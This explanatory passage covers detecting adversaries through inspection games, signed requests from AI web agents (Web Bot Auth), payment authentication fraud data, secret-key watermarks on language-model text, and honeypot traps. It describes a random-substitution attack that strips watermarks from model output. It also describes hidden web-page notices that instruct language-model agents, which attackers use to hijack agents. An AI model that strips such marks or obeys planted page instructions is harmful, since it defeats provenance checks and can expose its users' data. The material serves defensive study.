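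von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyzes an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. Take the smallest case, with one visit and two months in which a plant's operator might secretly divert nuclear material. A successful diversion is worth 1 to the operator, and getting caught costs 1. The operator can see whether the inspector has come.

If the operator can predict which month the inspector will visit, the operator acts in the other month and gains 1. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the visit for the second. An operator who acts in the first month then gains 1 two times in three and is caught and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. An operator who waits can act safely only if the inspector has already used the visit, which also averages 1/3. Making the visit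 unpredictable therefore cuts the operator's average gain from 1 to 1/3.

A bank or website doesn't know how many attacks it has already missed, but von Stengel proves that the inspector doesn't need this information. The best inspection probabilities depend only on how many visits and periods remain, not on how many violations have succeeded or how many more the operator intends. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained the operator.

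### Defenders who commit first

In a zero-sum game, a defender loses nothing by having to announce the probabilities in its mixed strategy before the attacker moves. This follows from the minmax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved and for which Freund and Schapire's analysis includes a new proof. The website in the example could publish its 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% and still get −2.2, as long as it hid each draw.

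Announcing the chance of a visit can help when both sides would prefer no violation. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 if it catches the operator, because the inspection agreement has failed, and still loses 1 if a diversion succeeds. If the players choose at the same time, the operator diverts material in the first month with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector first commits publicly to the same 1/3 chance of a visit, the operator's best reply is to obey the rules until the inspector has used the visit. The inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3, and the operator's gain is unchanged.

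The operator is indifferent at exactly 1/3, but the inspector could make obeying the better choice by raising the probability very slightly. Making the commitment believable is harder. An inspector who expects the operator to obey would rather save the visit, and an operator who realizes this will stop obeying. Von Stengel's solution is to let a public randomizing device, such as a roulette wheel, decide whether the inspector goes.

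The website could commit to flagging rates that drive attackers away altogether. To make attacks at every speed worthless, it would have to flag the four speeds 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. That would flag 35% of normal users and give the website a payoff of −2.8, which is worse than tolerating attackers who each gain 1. With these numbers, deterrence is worthwhile only if the false-alarm weight is below 5.

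A field trial in Chile suggests that real people respond to unpredictable checks largely as these games predict. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to vary inspections of market vendors during the annual September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. Surveyors posing as shoppers tried to buy the fish and recorded what happened. Predictable inspections became less and less effective as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets.

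Frequent inspections also worked less well than occasional ones, although in the simplest inspection games an additional visit can only help the inspector. Vendors learned from each visit what inspectors overlooked, and many began to hide their hake and sell it to customers who asked. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which the chance of avoiding a fine during a visit rises with the number of past visits. Random timing made visits harder to predict, but it couldn't stop vendors from learning how to pass them.

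## Evidence that does not depend on behavior: keys, signatures and traps

A learning adversary improves in small steps, as the fish vendors in Chile did with each inspection. Requiring a secret key prevents this. A guess with 127 of the key's 128 bits right fails in the same way as a random guess, so the adversary learns nothing about what to try next. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion a second would take about 10 billion billion years, so an adversary has to steal the key, find a flaw in the cryptography or get someone who holds the key to use it.

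Other checks require something expensive to get in large numbers, such as a phone registered to each account, so a bot can't pass them just by imitating people perfectly.

### Signed requests from web agents

A web agent usually identifies itself in a line of text that any program can copy. Its IP address is weak evidence too, because agents in the cloud often share addresses with other customers. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses a digital signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the steps:

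1. The agent's operator creates a private key, keeps it secret, and publishes a matching public key at a web address.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short record that includes the website's domain, the current time and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request and normally says where to find the public key.
4. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

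Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it. Because the signature covers the domain, a shop that receives a signed request can't reuse it to pose as the agent at another shop. Someone who captures the request could still send it to the same site again until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A site can also prevent reuse by requiring each request to include a number that works only once. Stolen keys are a bigger problem, because the protocol has no way to revoke them. The operator can only remove a stolen key from its published list, and each site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the list.

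By late 2026 many large companies supported the protocol, but few signed all their requests. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign their requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the protocol as a working draft on September 1 (*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test with only some of its agents. Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) quotes a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, who said that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant around October 12 without announcing it. The researcher saw relatively few signed requests and said that websites still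 needed fingerprinting to recognize the rest.

When an agent signs only some of its visits, the signatures do little to expose impostors like the fake agent that tried stolen passwords on an online marketplace. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 genuine visits to a site and impostors make 100 under its name. If the agent signs 5% of its visits, the site receives 950 genuine unsigned visits and 100 fake ones. The chance that a visit is fake is then 9.5% if it is unsigned, compared with 9.1% across all visits. If the agent signs every visit, every unsigned visit under its name is fake.

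Even if every honest company signed its agents' requests, that would not expose an agent that claims to be a person. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* working group explicitly excludes techniques for telling bots that don't participate from ordinary visitors. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. Choudhary and colleagues note that websites fall back on behavioral detection for such agents.

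Signatures can make that detection more useful, though. Suppose a site receives 900 harmless automated visits and 100 malicious ones. If 800 of the harmless visits carry signatures, the site can set those aside, leaving 200 automated visits, of which 50% are malicious instead of 10%. A flag for automation is then much stronger evidence that a visit is malicious.

A valid signature also doesn't identify the person using the agent. A criminal who opens an account with a reputable agent service gets that service's signature on every request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents that act for millions of people hide individual users from websites. A site that sees abuse may have to choose between blocking everyone who uses the agent and tolerating the abuser. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one user's account and lets a site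 act against that account alone (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026).

*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that knowing who sent an agent does not settle whether to let it in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends limiting the action itself with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo mistakes. These limits also apply to agents that work inside a customer's own browser, where the service may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

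### Strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires a payer to give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. European law has required it for most electronic payments since 2019, with exemptions. For remote payments, the resulting code works only for one amount and one recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

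The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, compares card payments with and without strong customer authentication (SCA) in the European Economic Area (EEA). In 2024, the fraud rate within the EEA was twice as high without SCA. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require SCA, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

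These ratios don't measure the effect of SCA exactly, because banks and merchants don't choose at random which payments to exempt. Many exempt payments are small contactless purchases, which carry little risk, so the ratio within the EEA may understate the benefit. Selection even reverses the comparison for bank transfers, where those with SCA have the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB explain that exempt transfers include many that fraudsters rarely target, such as payments between a customer's own accounts.

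The table shows fraud as a share of the value of card payments in 2024. Ranges cover the two halves of the year.

| Card payments | Fraud rate |
|---|---|
| In person | 0.007% |
| Remote, all | 0.091% |
| Remote, no SCA: recipient on the customer's trusted list | 0.02–0.03% |
| Remote, no SCA: automatic analysis found low risk | 0.08–0.09% |
| Remote, no SCA: merchant charged the card under an earlier permission | 0.12–0.15% |

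The fourth row tests transaction scoring, since it covers payments that went through without SCA because a scoring system rated them safe enough. Their fraud rate was about the same as for remote card payments in general, so the scoring did not pick out unusually safe payments, though the rate might have been higher without it. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters aim for payments likely to qualify for an exemption, which would let them avoid SCA without needing any of the customer's secrets.

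Attackers can also get around it by deceiving the customer. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. Manipulation accounted for the whole increase, growing from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

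In these cases SCA works as intended, but it proves only that someone with the customer's credentials approved the payment, not that the customer understood it. The EBA (2025) concluded that SCA remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, and that countering manipulation requires additional measures. One is checking the recipient's name before a transfer, which became mandatory for most banks in the euro area in October 2025.

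### Watermarks with a secret key

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a model's output. In one common design, before choosing each token, the model uses a secret key and the preceding text to mark part of its vocabulary as "green", then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The green tokens change at every step, so no particular word reveals the watermark. A detector with the key can identify the green tokens and count them.

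Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. A 200-token text written without the key should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A text with 144 green tokens is 6.2 standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion texts. The developer can calculate this false-positive rate in advance, provided the text doesn't repeat itself much. Detectors of unmarked AI text have no such guarantee, because their false-positive rates depend on each person's writing style.

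Some designs hide the watermark completely from anyone without the key, because a marked text, averaged over all possible keys, has exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one. An adversary can still destroy a watermark without finding it.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can be strong under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without clearly lowering the quality of the output. The assumptions are:

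- The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the original prompt as well as before.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from the original to almost any other good answer.

The attacker replaces a few words at random, keeps the change if the text is still good enough, and repeats, without seeing the key, the detector or any scores. After enough changes, the result is close to a random good answer and no longer depends on the starting text. Since the key affected only the starting text, the detector's catch rate falls to about its false-positive rate, the rate at which it flags text written without the key. The strong claim predicts the same outcome for behavioral detectors.

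Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A much smaller model suggested the replacement words. The table shows how many standard deviations the detector's count was above its average for unmarked text. The last column gives GPT-4's comparison of the two versions, where −1 means a strong preference for the original and 1 means a strong preference for the altered text.

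| Watermark | Before | After | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens that change at each step | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| One fixed set of green tokens | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Key determines the random choice of each token | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% flags texts that score above 1.645, and all three averages fell below that. The first average was so close to the threshold that many individual texts probably still exceeded it. However, few schools would accept wrongly flagging one honest essay in 20, and lowering the false-positive rate to 1% raises the threshold to 2.33, so more of the altered texts would escape detection.

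How much the theorem matters depends on what the attacker needs from the text. The attack preserves quality but not meaning. That is enough for a student, who can hand in any essay that would earn the same grade, but not for someone who needs to keep a particular argument or set of facts. That person has to paraphrase, which Zhang and colleagues say has had mixed success against watermarks designed to withstand edits. Both watermarking and the attack depend on there being many good answers, so a question with only one leaves no room for a watermark.

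Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers, because those models will be better at judging quality. The researchers still think weak watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of change, can keep AI text out of training data, trace exact copies and make misuse less convenient.

Evidence from 2025 fits this more modest aim. In Nasery and colleagues' test of model fingerprints, the watermark still matched on about a third of questions under attack. That may be enough for an owner who can ask many questions, but not for a teacher with only one essay. PAN, the workshop that also runs the contest for AI-text detectors, added a watermarking task in 2026. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, each team's software adds a watermark to an existing text, the organizers run the text through automated edits that the teams don't know about, and the software then has to find the watermark.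 The software runs in an isolated environment so that it can't pass information between the two steps. The task measures how well a watermark survives unfamiliar edits, but it doesn't include an attacker who studies one watermark and adapts to it. A high score would therefore show that a system is a good weak watermark.

A watermark match shows that a model with the key probably produced the text, but not who asked for it. Not finding one shows very little, since many models don't watermark their text and people can run open models without a watermark.

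### Traps for agents that follow instructions

A honeypot is something that a legitimate visitor has no reason to touch, so touching it is suspicious. Drosera, an open-source tool for websites, builds one for language models. It adds a notice to each page, invisible to people, that asks automated visitors to register at a certain address and describe their task in a sentence. A conventional crawler follows links but doesn't understand requests written in English, so a visitor that complies is probably using a language model.

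Drosera calls this proof, which is too strong a word for the first half of the request, visiting the registration page. A simple program that collects anything resembling a web address could do that without understanding the notice. A relevant sentence about the visitor's work is much better evidence.

Every notice contains a different ticket, which the website signs with a secret key. If a visitor uses a ticket, the website can confirm that the ticket is genuine and identify the visit it came from. An adversary therefore can't block the trap with a list of known tickets, or forge a ticket to make another visitor look like an agent. A ticket issued to one visitor but used by another also shows that the two are sharing data.

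But the fresh ticket protects the trap only while the adversary doesn't know what kind of trap it is. An adversary can pass Drosera's test by doing nothing, whereas passing a signature check requires a secret. Once developers know that websites hide such notices, they can remove invisible text before the model reads the page, or train the model to ignore requests addressed to automated visitors. Changing the ticket or the wording doesn't help much against an agent that ignores all such notices. Because developers can control whether an agent complies, a trap that relies on compliance is closer to a behavioral detector than to a key.

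Even developers who have never heard of Drosera have a reason to train agents to ignore unexpected instructions on a web page, since attackers use such instructions to hijack agents. As agents become more secure, fewer will fall for the trap, and those that do will tend to be the poorly secured ones.

A website could make the instruction harder to ignore by requiring visitors to follow it before they can, for example, submit a form. People would then have to follow it too, which turns the trap into a CAPTCHA. Varying the challenge prevents an agent from memorizing answers, but the agent can still learn the general skill, and a capable model may already have it.

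Planted passwords are harder to evade, because an adversary can't be sure of avoiding them without giving up the real passwords too. Drosera counts the use of a planted password as a sign of hostile intent, since no legitimate user has one. If 10 of the 100 passwords in a stolen file are fake and a thief tries 20 at random, the chance of avoiding all the fakes is only about 10%. Even a thief who knows the file contains fakes can't tell which they are without testing them, and testing a fake sets off the trap. This protection disappears if the fakes look different from real passwords, or if the thief can check them somewhere the defender isn't watching.

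### Costs to honest users

Each of these checks spares some honest users a false alarm but has a drawback. Signed requests require nothing of people who browse for themselves, but operators of automated tools have to give up their anonymity. In its charter, which covers web archives and link checkers as well as AI agents, the IETF acknowledges that authentication can burden both bots and websites. Cloudflare counts a bot as verified only after its operator registers. If many websites blocked unsigned traffic, a small archive or research project might need approval from a few large companies to read the web.

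Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a more private alternative. An outside organization vets each bot and gives it a credential, and the bot proves to a website that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. The website can limit how many requests each credential allows, but can't block a particular bot or connect its visits. Bots trying stolen passwords also become harder to spot. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a bot could collect many credentials if registration were cheap. At their example price of $100 each, 1,000 credentials would cost an attacker $100,000, but a hobbyist with one harmless bot would have to pay too. Their design is an early draft that has had little security analysis.

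SCA affects far more people, because it adds a step to ordinary payments and can shut out customers who don't have a suitable phone. The exemptions reduce this burden. In 2024, about 60% of electronic card payments went through without SCA. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers that year, compared with 38% for cards. One likely reason is that someone who approved a transfer has a weaker claim to a refund, even if a criminal tricked them into it.

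Watermarks put honest writers at less risk of false accusation than detectors of unmarked text do. Several of those detectors are biased against non-native English speakers, according to research that Zhang and colleagues cite. A writer who never used the model has only a small, known chance of triggering a watermark detector. But a writer who does trigger it can't check the result without the key and has to trust whoever holds it. Publishing the detector would solve that problem but also let anyone test altered texts until one escaped detection.

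Traps don't affect most people, although a screen reader may read a hidden notice aloud unless the website hides it from screen readers too. Traps pose more risk to people who use agents. An agent that answers Drosera's question about what it is working on could reveal its user's health or finances to the website. A website that blocks every agent it traps also turns away people who rely on an agent because they find websites hard to use.
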